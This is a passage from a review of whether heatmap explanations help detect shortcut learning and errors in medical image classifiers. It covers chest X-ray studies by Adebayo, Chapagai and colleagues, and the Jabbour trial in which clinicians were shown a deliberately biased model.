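DeGrave and colleagues knew how the data had been assembled and had reason to suspect the source. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help a person who has no such suspicion. They planted shortcuts in knee X-rays, dog photographs, and hand X-rays from which a network had to judge bone age. The shortcuts were a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of stripes, and a blurred background. Each appeared in the training images of only one class, such as the hands of children before puberty.

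To check whether a network had learned a shortcut, the team added the shortcut to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If the network then switched more than 85% of these images to the class linked to the shortcut, the team counted it as relying on the shortcut. If it switched fewer than 10% for every shortcut tested, they counted it as clean.

On tagged hand films, heatmaps for networks that relied on the tag closely resembled an ideal map marking only the tag, with a similarity (SSIM) of 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method. Heatmaps for clean networks, which hardly used the tag, also resembled the ideal map, with a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61. A printed tag has many sharp edges, which some heatmap methods tend to trace whatever the network has learned. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to test experimentally whether the network relies on it, and an auditor who skips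 that test may reject a sound model.

Adebayo and colleagues then compared maps for films without the tag, to simulate an auditor who does not know what to look for. They concluded that the maps do not reveal the shortcut, but their results are less clear-cut. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the reliant and clean networks' maps of hand films was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the paper's own scale, so the maps did differ. Still, a real auditor has no clean copy of the network for comparison, and she could not tell from a difference between two maps that a tag was the cause.

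*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from networks with and without a shortcut, and suggests, more hopefully, that some methods may be effective even when the shortcut is unknown. The comparison is a way to choose between explanation methods, and it too requires both kinds of network.

TCAV, the concept method, detected the tag and the stripes well if the user tested for them by name, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. It missed the blur even when the user tested for it. When the user tested only clinical concepts, the results for networks that relied on a shortcut were statistically indistinguishable from those for clean networks.

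The team also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some knew the classifier might rely on a shortcut. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Reliant model, no warning | Reliant model, warning |
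|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, each type of explanation lowered the reliant model's rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Influential training images lowered the clean model's rating by the same amount. Only participants who had both a warning and the concept scores rejected the reliant model. Identifying dog breeds is very different from radiology, and a specialist might notice more on a chest X-ray, but she would also have to know which of its oddities are irrelevant to the disease.

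### Signals that have no location

In the experiments of Adebayo and colleagues, the heatmaps did not reliably show that a network depended on the blur, even though the blur had a definite location, the background. Other shortcuts have no location at all. They are properties of the whole image, whereas a heatmap can only assign importance to places. Suppose that one hospital's films are slightly brighter than another's, and a classifier's score depends only on the average brightness of the $N$ pixels $x_i$:

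$$f(x) = \frac{w}{N}\sum_i x_i, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \frac{w}{N}$$

Here $w$ is a fixed weight. The gradient is the same at every pixel, so a gradient map is uniform. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline multiplies that constant by each pixel's brightness, so its map is a scaled copy of the X-ray. The bones stand out because they are bright, and an auditor could easily conclude that the classifier relied on the anatomy.

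A gradient map is even more misleading when the shortcut is contrast. If the score depends on how widely the pixel values spread around their mean $\bar{x}$, the gradient at a pixel is proportional to $x_i - \bar{x}$. Its magnitude is largest in the brightest and darkest parts of the film, such as the bones and the air-filled lungs. The map would therefore look like the chest, even though it would be perfectly faithful to the classifier.

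Covering one region at a time does not help either, because each region contributes only a little. The auditor has to change the brightness or contrast of the whole X-ray, and she will do that only if she thinks to test for it.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers as "detectives" for particular shortcuts, including sharpness and contrast. If a detective can separate a collection's positive films from its negative ones, the collection contains that shortcut. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection of COVID-19 films, but neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This approach examines the data and needs no heatmap, but a clean result covers only the shortcuts for which someone has built a detective.

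Adebayo and colleagues cite another example, a hip-fracture detector that relied on the type of scanner. A scanner can leave traces across the whole image, so a heatmap highlighting the hip would not show whether the detector was responding to a fracture or to the scanner.

### Trying to prove an explanation wrong

Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, argue that a heatmap is only a measurement. They reserve the word "explanation" for a statement in words that predicts what the model will do with new images, and they say researchers should look for images that contradict it. They tried this on a published model that uses microscope slides to estimate the risk from colorectal cancer. Earlier analyses had suggested that the model gives higher scores to disorganised tumours and to tumour cells invading fat, and lower scores to well-organised tissue and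 immune cells.

To test this, they moved a small window across a slide so that one feature gradually came into view, and watched how the score changed. Fat among the tumour cells raised it, as predicted, and did so very consistently. Healthy glands also raised it, which contradicted the explanation. Immune cells raised it in the example they present, but many other areas with immune cells had low scores. The test is quick but imperfect, because as one feature enters the window, something else leaves on the other side.

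They then measured how well different explanations predicted the model's scores on 132 patches of tissue. GPT-4o, a general-purpose vision-language model, described each patch and used a given explanation to guess whether the score was high or low. The detailed explanation and a one-line version, in which tumour cells raise the score and immune cells lower it, both gave an AUC of 0.62. A nonsense explanation about cows and camels gave 0.55. On the 29 patches with the most extreme scores, the detailed version reached 0.79 and the one-line version 0.77. The extra detail therefore added almost nothing measurable, though GPT-4o's limited skill with tissue images may have hidden a difference.

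The auditor can intervene more cleanly on a chest X-ray. She can cover a marker, move it or paste it into another X-ray, and compare the effect with that of random patches. Haynes covered parts of X-rays to measure how much COVID-19 classifiers depended on areas outside the lungs. Classifiers pretrained on other chest X-rays depended less on those areas than classifiers pretrained on everyday photographs, and their performance fell less on other data sets. DeGrave and colleagues' networks had also been pretrained on everyday photographs.

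An intervention can also miss a shortcut. If a classifier uses both the marker and the patient's posture, changing the marker alone may barely move the output, as with the positive film whose probability stayed at about 99%. A large effect that random patches do not reproduce is strong evidence that the classifier relies on the changed feature. A small effect rules out little beyond reliance on that feature for that film.

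### Why clean heatmaps do not clear a model

An auditor can follow up a suspicious heatmap by editing the feature it marks, but she has nothing to edit if none of the heatmaps look suspicious. This can happen even when the model uses a shortcut. The shortcut signal may have no location, lie in the same region as the disease, or be missing from the films she looks at. For example, only 408 of the 112,528 films in the NIH and web collection came from the web, and arrows appear only on those films. An auditor who drew 100 films at random would have about a 70% chance of drawing none from the web, and so would never see the arrows. She would do better to draw equal numbers from each source and each class.

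DeGrave and colleagues call explainable AI a prerequisite for clinical use. Their own case supports using it to search for faults, but not approving a classifier because an audit found none.

Since a search can miss shortcuts, it is safer to remove them from the data before training. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* offers software that checks large collections and flags films for manual review. In Physics World, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every participating hospital contribute both positive and negative films. The proportions also matter, because a classifier can still use the hospital to predict disease if one hospital has far more of it than another, as in the pneumonia study. With equal proportions, a hospital's marker or scanner no longer predicts the diagnosis on its own, even if nobody has thought to check for it. But balancing the hospitals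 does not remove shortcuts that come with the patient, such as a chest drain.

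## Using heatmaps to catch errors at a new hospital

Even a classifier that uses no shortcuts flags some films wrongly, and its errors may be different at a hospital that supplied none of its training films. A radiologist there needs to know whether the flag on the film she is reading is correct. If plausible heatmaps came mostly with correct flags, software could score every heatmap and warn her about the suspicious ones.

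To test this idea, Chapagai and colleagues trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on films from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They then ran both models on 21,834 other NIH films, 720 films from Stanford Hospital in California and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. They counted each pairing of a film with a finding, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, as one decision. With up to 12 findings per film, each model made 303,768 decisions.

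They fixed three hypotheses before the analysis. The first was that heatmaps for the same finding would be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital. The second was that heatmaps for wrong flags would be less concentrated on the chest than heatmaps for correct flags. The third was that a program already using the model's confidence to detect errors would do better if it also used the heatmaps.

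Only 36% of the convolutional network's flags were correct at NIH, 53% at Stanford and 43% in Hanoi. The network flags a finding when its estimated probability passes a threshold, and the thresholds the team had tuned at NIH worked badly elsewhere. At Stanford, the network still usually ranked films with oedema (fluid in the lungs) above films without it (AUC 0.83), but it flagged only about one of the 121 films that had it. The mix of errors therefore differed between hospitals, and a warning about individual decisions would have been especially useful.

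### Scoring maps and confidence

A radiologist judges a map by eye, but comparing hundreds of thousands of maps requires a number. Chapagai and colleagues used anatomical enrichment. Software outlines the lungs and heart on each film, and the team drew a slightly larger chest region around them. Enrichment compares how much of the map's total colour, or attribution, lies in that region with how much of the image the region covers:

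$$E = \frac{\text{share of attribution inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}$$

If the chest region covers half the film and contains 80% of the attribution, enrichment is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. A map that spreads its colour evenly over the film scores 1, and one that concentrates its colour outside the chest scores less than 1. Dividing by the chest's share of the film corrects for differences in how hospitals frame the chest. Without this correction, a tightly cropped film would score higher for the same model behaviour.

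Their main measure of confidence was the decision margin, which is how far the model's probability $p$ lies above the threshold $t$ on the log-odds scale:

$$m = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{t}{1-t}$$

With a threshold of 0.2 and a probability of 0.5, for example, the margin is about 1.39. The model raises a flag when the margin is positive, and a larger margin means a more confident flag. As a second measure of confidence, the team ran the model on each film's mirror image and checked how closely the two probabilities agreed.

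They used an error-detection AUC to measure how well each of these scores detects wrong flags. This AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct flag scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. If it is below 0.5, wrong flags tend to score higher.

### Where the maps pointed

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared how well seven heatmap methods and radiologists located findings that were really there on chest X-rays from Stanford. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others independently outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. A heatmap scored a hit if its strongest point fell inside the reference outline.

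Grad-CAM generally located findings better than the other methods, but its hit rate was 29% lower than the radiologists' on average. The gap was widest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. This is unsurprising, because a single cell of Grad-CAM's coarse grid may cover a whole lung nodule. Saporta and colleagues also point out that a poor hit rate can't show whether the model relied on the wrong region or the heatmap method misreported which region the model relied on.

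Chapagai and colleagues used the same benchmark for their own models. The strongest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of findings with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. Results varied widely by finding. The convolutional network's maps hit 96.4% of the enlarged hearts at NIH, but only 5.3% of the cases of pleural thickening (a thickened lining around the lung) in Hanoi.

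A radiologist cannot use a hit rate to judge whether a flag is correct, because a wrong flag has no true finding for the map to hit. She also has no reference outline for a new patient. In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) examined the maps produced for false positives on the Hanoi films. According to Chapagai and colleagues, Zain's group concluded that overlap with a radiologist's box is not evidence of a correct diagnosis.

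### Maps for correct and wrong flags

The convolutional network's Grad-CAM maps were concentrated on the chest whether its flags were right or wrong. Median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and incorrect flags at every site, and fewer than 3% of flags had maps with enrichment below 1. A radiologist who rejected only flags whose maps mostly highlighted areas outside the chest would therefore reject very few. A map that passed her check would have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so it should barely change her confidence in the flag.

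Finer differences in enrichment did not help much either. The table gives the error-detection AUC for flags. The last two columns are for programs that Chapagai and colleagues fitted to NIH films. One combined the scores from the margin and the mirror-image check, and the other also included enrichment.

| Model and site | Margin | Enrichment | Combined confidence | Combined confidence plus enrichment |
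|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| Convolutional, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

Enrichment was near chance everywhere except for the convolutional network in Hanoi, where the margin still did better. Grad-CAM's weaknesses do not explain this pattern, because LIME and SHAP maps showed it too on a smaller sample of films. For the convolutional network, their enrichment was at or below chance at NIH (0.496 for LIME and 0.454 for SHAP) and above chance in Hanoi (0.600 and 0.556). For the transformer, both methods stayed near chance at every site.

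Much of the Hanoi result probably comes from the mix of findings. When Chapagai and colleagues looked at one finding at a time, the convolutional network's median AUC for enrichment was only 0.53 in Hanoi. Their counts suggest why pooling the findings gave a higher figure. The network flagged infiltration (a hazy patch in the lung) 195 times in Hanoi, but only 58 films there showed it, so at least 137 of those flags were wrong. Infiltration maps also had low enrichment, with a median of 1.33 against 1.94 for enlarged hearts. Low scores could therefore go with wrong flags simply because low scores were often for infiltration flags, and a radiologist can already see which finding a flag is for.

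The hypothesis that heatmaps would become less concentrated at a new hospital had mixed support. For the convolutional network, enrichment fell for five of the six findings that the team could compare at Stanford and for four of ten in Hanoi. For the transformer, it fell for some findings and rose for others. A hospital could use such changes as a sign that its films differ from the training films, but it could not tell from them whether the model has become less reliable.

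### When the rule reverses

Adding enrichment to the confidence scores did not meaningfully improve error detection for either model at any site. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, any gain in AUC was at most 0.011. In Hanoi, enrichment lowered the AUC of the convolutional network's error detector by 0.023.

This happened because the relation between enrichment and correctness reversed. At NIH, among flags with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the program learned to count concentration against a flag, with a weight of −0.071. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more often correct, but the program still counted concentration against them. When the team refitted it to Hanoi labels, the weight became +0.348, but the AUC rose by only 0.009, which was not distinguishable from zero.

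A hospital could not have predicted this reversal from its supplier's validation data. Testing the rule on more NIH films would have confirmed a relation that did not hold in Hanoi.

The convolutional network raised 1,160 flags in Hanoi, of which 656 (56.6%) were wrong. Suppose the radiologists have time to follow up only half of them. A random selection of 580 would include about 328 wrong flags. Selecting the 580 with the largest margins would reduce that to about 244 (42.1%), while selecting the 580 with the highest enrichment would reduce it only to about 292 (50.3%).

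These counts also give likelihood ratios. The more confident half contains 67% of the correct flags and 37% of the wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.8. The ratio for the half with the highest enrichment is about 1.3. At NIH, the same selection by enrichment gives a ratio slightly below 1, and it raised the share of flags that were wrong from 0.636 to 0.648.

Even in Hanoi, confidence is not reliable enough to justify discarding flags, because the less confident half still contains about 168 correct ones, a third of the total. It would be more sensible to use the margin to decide which flags radiologists read first or which need a second reader.

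### Why the map is not a second opinion

The convolutional network's map and its score come from the same numbers. In the notation of the Grad-CAM formula, with $w^c_k$ for the fixed weight of channel $k$ and $b^c$ for a constant called the bias, the score is

$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}$$

The class activation map uses the same weights but skips the averaging, so its value at each position is

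$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

In such a network, Grad-CAM is this map divided by $Z$, with the negative values set to zero. Adding up the full map over all positions puts the average back in, apart from the factor $Z$:

$$\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = Z\,(y^c - b^c)$$

For example, a two-by-two grid might have the values 4 and 1 in the top row and 0 and −1 in the bottom row. The values add up to 4, so the score minus the bias is their mean, 1. Rearranging the values in any way, such as swapping the rows, leaves the score unchanged.

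Enrichment depends on the arrangement. Suppose the chest region is the top row, which covers half the image. Grad-CAM drops the −1, so all the remaining attribution lies in the chest and enrichment is 2. If the rows are swapped, none of it lies in the chest and enrichment is 0, although the score is the same.

In the experiments, enrichment failed because what it measured had little to do with whether a flag was correct. It was not repeating the margin, since the two were almost uncorrelated among flags. The equation does not apply to the transformer, which does not average its channels in this way, but the transformer's maps were no better at detecting wrong flags.

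### A partial exception for missed findings

Enrichment was more informative when the classifier had not flagged a finding. For the convolutional network, maps of missed findings were more concentrated on the chest than maps of findings that were truly absent. The error-detection AUC was 0.351 at NIH, 0.300 at Stanford and 0.221 in Hanoi. Because these values are well below 0.5, a program could reverse the rule and treat high enrichment as a warning, which would give an AUC of 0.779 in Hanoi.

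Chapagai and colleagues interpret these cases as near misses, in which the network detected evidence in the chest but not enough to cross the threshold. The margin already identifies most near misses, with an AUC of 0.842 in Hanoi, so adding enrichment to the program fitted at NIH raised the AUC by at most 0.002 for this network. Enrichment helped more once they refitted the program with labels from the new hospital, raising the AUC at Stanford by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer, and in Hanoi by 0.024 for the convolutional network.

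This could help a program that runs in the background and searches for missed findings. It would not help a radiologist who sees heatmaps only for findings that the classifier has flagged. It also requires labelled films from her hospital, and Chapagai and colleagues argue that these are better used to adjust thresholds and confidence scores. They did not compare the two uses directly. But in the oedema example the classifier ranked the films well and flagged almost none of those with oedema, so a lower threshold would probably have caught many of them.

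### What the study leaves open

Enrichment is a crude substitute for a radiologist's judgement. The chest region includes both lungs and the heart, so a map that highlights only the heart gets a high score even if the model flagged air around the lung. A radiologist would notice the mismatch. Chapagai and colleagues' results count against an automatic rule based on enrichment, but without a reader study they leave open whether radiologists can detect errors from details that enrichment ignores.

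Other measurements of the maps might also work better. For the convolutional network, enrichment from LIME maps correlated only weakly with enrichment from Grad-CAM and SHAP. Disagreement between methods might serve as a warning, but the team did not test this. Both models passed the weight randomisation test, so it is unlikely that the maps failed to detect errors simply because they ignored what the models had learned.

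The NIH labels, extracted from radiology reports, are another weakness. Some flags counted as wrong at NIH were probably correct, which would make any difference between the maps of correct and wrong flags harder to see. These label errors may also have contributed to the reversal between NIH and Hanoi, where five radiologists agreed on the labels. Stanford's labels came from panels of three or five radiologists, and enrichment did no better there, although the sample included only 10 films with a lung lesion and 16 with a pneumothorax.

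The work is a preprint. Its main result, that enrichment adds almost nothing to confidence, comes from the planned analysis. The team added the results for individual findings, the locally refitted programs and the comparison of half the flags afterwards, as exploratory analyses.

### Explanations that helped detect errors elsewhere

Some researchers have had more success with explanations other than heatmaps. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (Nguyen, Li and Peng, 2025) calculates a model's confidence from the order in which an image activates concepts that people can name. Compared with other confidence scores, this reduced the false positive rate of error detection by 3.7% on ImageNet, which contains everyday photographs, and by 9% on EuroSAT, which contains satellite images. The concepts are part of the error detector, so nobody has to judge whether they look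 plausible. The approach is promising for X-rays, but a hospital would still have to check that the relation between concepts and errors holds for its own patients.

*Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) uses the size of a formal explanation, together with the model's confidence, to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. A formal explanation is a set of pixels that, when held fixed, provably keeps the model's answer the same as long as the other pixels change only within set limits. A program that combined the two signals was 83% accurate on handwritten digits and 75% accurate on traffic signs. These accuracies do not measure how much the explanation contributed.

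Other work trains a second model to find errors from the heatmaps. *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation* (2024) does this for segmentation, in which a model outlines an object or organ. The idea is that heatmaps for correct and incorrect outlines may differ. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) trained a second model to predict steering errors and reported preliminary results. A trained model can use patterns that enrichment misses, but it can also learn patterns that hold only where it was trained.

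Driving researchers have directly compared this kind of monitoring with monitoring based on the model's confidence. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) tested monitors on more than 250 failures in a driving simulator. It reported that monitors based on the driving model's uncertainty detected 6–15% more failures than two existing monitors, one of which used attention maps. For chest X-rays, Chapagai and colleagues cite one attempt to combine explanation quality with confidence when deciding which cases to refer to a person. That attempt used a single dataset, and the gains were marginal.

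*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds for keeping such explanations even if they do not reproduce the model's reasoning. It argues that clinicians already rely on human explanations, which are often biased and can also encourage overconfidence, and that critics should not demand more of AI. It also suggests combining explanations with information about the institution that uses the system. The paper's position is compatible with the chest X-ray results because it allows that an explanation may be useful without justifying the model's output. But a colleague's explanation is easier to challenge than a heatmap. A radiologist can ask a colleague why he ruled out a collapsed lung, and the answer may reveal that he overlooked something.

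### Relying on confidence instead

The model's confidence has a better record of detecting errors, and it takes little extra computation because the model already produces it. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared many confidence scores for image classifiers. The best overall was a simple baseline, the probability that the model assigns to its answer. Bernhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, similarly found that none of the more advanced scores consistently beat this baseline on medical images. The error-detection AUC was above 0.75 on every dataset.

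For flags alone, Chapagai and colleagues found a lower range of 0.61 to 0.69. Keeping only the more confident half of the flags still reduced the share that were wrong by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model and site.

A model's confidence should also depend on how common a disease is. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) notes that decisions based on a model's probabilities shift when the balance of classes changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of patients at the training hospital have a finding but only 5% at the new one do, and that the finding looks the same at both. If a film's well-calibrated probability is 50% at the first hospital, it should be only about 17% at the second. The films still rank in the same order for that finding, but a threshold that suited the first hospital will produce too many wrong flags at the second. The new hospital can correct this with a sample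 of its own labelled films.

Clinicians may also misread a withheld prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a system that withheld uncertain predictions and told clinicians when it did. This partly reduced the harm from inaccurate predictions, but clinicians missed more cases that needed treatment than they did without any AI. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient was healthy. The effect appeared only in clinicians who had not used AI before. Clinicians could react the same way at a hospital that hides low-confidence flags, so it would be safer to refer those films explicitly for a second reading.

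## Clinicians shown a biased diagnostic model

A clinician might notice something in a heatmap that Chapagai and colleagues' enrichment score ignores, so only a trial with people can show whether heatmaps help them catch errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues reported such a trial in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, December 2023). They gave hospital clinicians a deliberately flawed model, and gave about half of them heatmaps that should have exposed the flaw.

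Many people expect explanations to reveal when a model relies on spurious correlations. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* suggests that they may help with this, and describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from whether a priest had visited. A doctor can see the problem immediately if "priest's visit" appears in a list of reasons, but an explanation that colours parts of an X-ray is harder to interpret.

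### Three planted biases

Physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states completed a web survey between April 2022 and January 2023. The survey presented nine case descriptions (vignettes) of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each vignette, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause. They judged each condition separately because a patient can have several at once.

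According to The Hospitalist, the first two vignettes came without AI, to measure the clinicians' baseline accuracy. The next six came with a model's score for each diagnosis, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. The last vignette came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

The trial's registry entry, University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes the biases. Each clinician encountered one of them:

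- Pneumonia always got a high score if the patient was 80 or older.
- Heart failure always got a high score if the patient's body mass index (BMI) was 30 or more.
- COPD always got a high score if the team had applied a certain filter to the X-ray.

The scores for the other two diagnoses came from the standard model. All three biases raise scores, so they mostly cause false alarms. For example, an 85-year-old with heart failure and no infection would get a high pneumonia score and might be given antibiotics she did not need.

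Jabbour and colleagues randomised 457 clinicians who completed at least one vignette, 231 to AI scores alone and 226 to AI scores with heatmaps. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports 572 participants, possibly because it includes people who dropped out early. Some demographic figures cover fewer than 457 people. The paper reports that 241 participants (57.7%) were women, which implies that about 418 stated their sex.

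### A map of the wrong organ

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows two of the heatmaps. The standard model's map, for a patient with pneumonia, highlights an area of the lung that doctors would consider relevant. The age-biased model's map highlights the collar bones, other chest bones and vertebrae. The team had trained this model to predict age and presented its output as a pneumonia score. Bones lose density with age, so they can indicate a patient's age. The patient in the second example did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway.

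The map was implausible as an explanation of pneumonia, but it seems to have been faithful to the model. A clinician who understood it would have concluded that the score had nothing to do with infection. She could not have concluded that the patient was free of pneumonia, because people over 80 often have it. Her best response would have been to diagnose the patient without the AI, which would have returned her accuracy to baseline.

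Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the biased model's heatmaps focused entirely on areas unrelated to the condition. Her team had expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the scores. Such an obvious warning made this an unusually easy test for heatmaps. The heatmaps in Chapagai and colleagues' study rarely gave one as clear.

The filter is harder to identify from the map than age or weight because it changes the whole X-ray rather than one area. A clinician might notice that the map looked odd but could not have worked out from it that a filter was responsible.

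### Accuracy with and without heatmaps

Without AI, the clinicians made the right judgement 73.0% of the time. The table shows the percentage-point change with each kind of AI support.

| AI support | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, scores only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model, scores and heatmaps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, scores only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
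| Biased model, scores and heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, clinicians with heatmaps were about 2.3 points more accurate than those without, but the difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the explanations had "seemingly no effect", but the data are compatible with heatmaps restoring almost two thirds of the accuracy lost with the biased model. They are not compatible with a full recovery, because even the most favourable end of the interval leaves clinicians with heatmaps 4.9 points below their baseline.

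The drop in accuracy without heatmaps came mainly from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed a condition the patient did not have. This is expected from biases that only raise scores.

With the standard model, the gain was 1.5 points larger when heatmaps were shown. The two confidence intervals overlap heavily, so this is weak evidence that the heatmaps helped.

The clinicians in this trial followed a badly flawed model even when it came with no explanation, so they did not trust it too little. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care*, however, argues that clinicians must be able to interpret AI recommendations before they will trust them.

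### Why clinicians may have missed the warning

The trial did not test why the heatmaps failed to help. Jabbour's account, in the University of Michigan statement, is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. For the age-biased model, the clinician would have to know that the colours mark what drove the score, notice that they lie on bone, and conclude that the model was responding to something other than pneumonia. The heatmap does not indicate age or bone density, so the clinician would have to guess at those.

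According to AuntMinnie, 66.7% of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, and only 31.6% had used a decision support tool before. Warning them might have helped, although in the dog-breed experiment by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, a warning made a difference with concept scores but not with heatmaps.

Some clinicians may also have read the heatmap as showing where the disease was. This works reasonably well for the standard model, whose map in the published example marks the lung. On a frontal X-ray, the ribs and collar bones overlap the lungs, so a clinician could mistake colour on a bone for colour on the lung behind it. If she then looked there for pneumonia, she might well find something hazy, since these patients all had respiratory failure, and the map would have made the wrong diagnosis more convincing.

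Time pressure may also have affected the results. In a later survey with the same number of cases, the team told clinicians to expect to spend about 20 minutes, or a little over two minutes per case. If the pace was similar in this trial, participants had little time to study a map after reading the history and laboratory results. However, clinicians on a busy ward may have no more time than that.

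Another possible reason is that the participants lacked specialist knowledge. They treat patients with respiratory failure, but reading X-rays is not their main job. Jabbour and colleagues acknowledged that other clinicians might have understood the explanations better. A radiologist would probably notice sooner that the colours followed the skeleton, but might still not know what to conclude from it.

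### From a survey to a hospital ward

Participants may have been less careful than they would be with real patients, because a wrong answer in a web survey harms nobody. They also could not examine the patient again, order another test or ask a radiologist about the X-ray. For these reasons, a biased model could do less harm in practice than it did in the trial. The participants were also younger than the average clinician, with a median age of 34.

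Other features of the trial could lead it to overestimate how well clinicians spot errors in practice. Half of the AI vignettes used a biased model, and its maps were meant to look obviously wrong. On a ward, a clinician might see dozens of reasonable outputs before a bad one, and the bad one might come with a plausible map. The trial could also underestimate clinicians, who would use the same tool for months and could learn from their patients' outcomes. Participants saw only three biased vignettes, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern.

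The trial also tested only biases that raise scores. A model that misses pneumonia in some group of patients would cause a different kind of error, and the clinician might have no heatmap that could reveal it.

### Hiding wrong predictions instead of explaining them

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, a follow-up by the same research group, studied a system that withheld some predictions and told clinicians when it did. The study involved 259 clinicians in nine US states and 45 real cases from one medical centre. It used a model's own mistakes instead of a planted bias.

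The table gives the results for the conditions on which the system would withhold its prediction. A false positive is an unnecessary treatment, such as antibiotics for a patient without pneumonia, and a false negative is a needed treatment that is not given.

| Measure | No AI | All predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 55% | 41% |
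| False negative rate | 31% | 41% | 42% |

In the follow-up, wrong predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 12 points, close to the 11.3-point drop in diagnostic accuracy in the earlier trial. The harm can therefore occur without an artificial bias, and it includes both missed and unnecessary treatments. The follow-up had no heatmaps, so it did not test the earlier result about explanations.

Hiding the wrong predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to about their baseline. The increase in missed treatments remained, even though clinicians had to confirm beforehand that a withheld prediction was not evidence for or against the condition. The paper suggests that the diagnoses still on the screen may have come to mind more easily than the hidden ones.

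The result challenges the assumption in earlier simulations that clinicians decide the same way when an AI abstains as when they have no AI. The simulations rely on this assumption because they combine decisions that people and models made separately. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses*, for example, found that a system that read X-rays first and left uncertain ones to clinicians did better than either the model or the physicians alone.

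The follow-up used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. It hid all the wrong ones and some correct ones, which made up about 11% of the hidden predictions. A real system has to estimate which predictions are wrong and would presumably do worse.

In an exploratory analysis, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 points among physicians. Hiding the predictions recovered 13 points for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants but only 2 for the physicians. The study was too small to test these subgroup differences formally.

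### The "false hope" argument

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, had already argued that explanations are a poor basis for decisions about individual patients. Their target was post hoc explanations, which a separate method computes for a model that was not built to explain itself. Their case, as both critics and defenders present it, has three main premises:

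- A post hoc explanation only approximates how the model works. It may be accurate for most patients and misleading for this one.
- A clinician usually cannot tell whether an explanation for one patient makes sense, so she falls back on her own intuition about it.
- An explanation of how a model reached its output does not show that the output is true.

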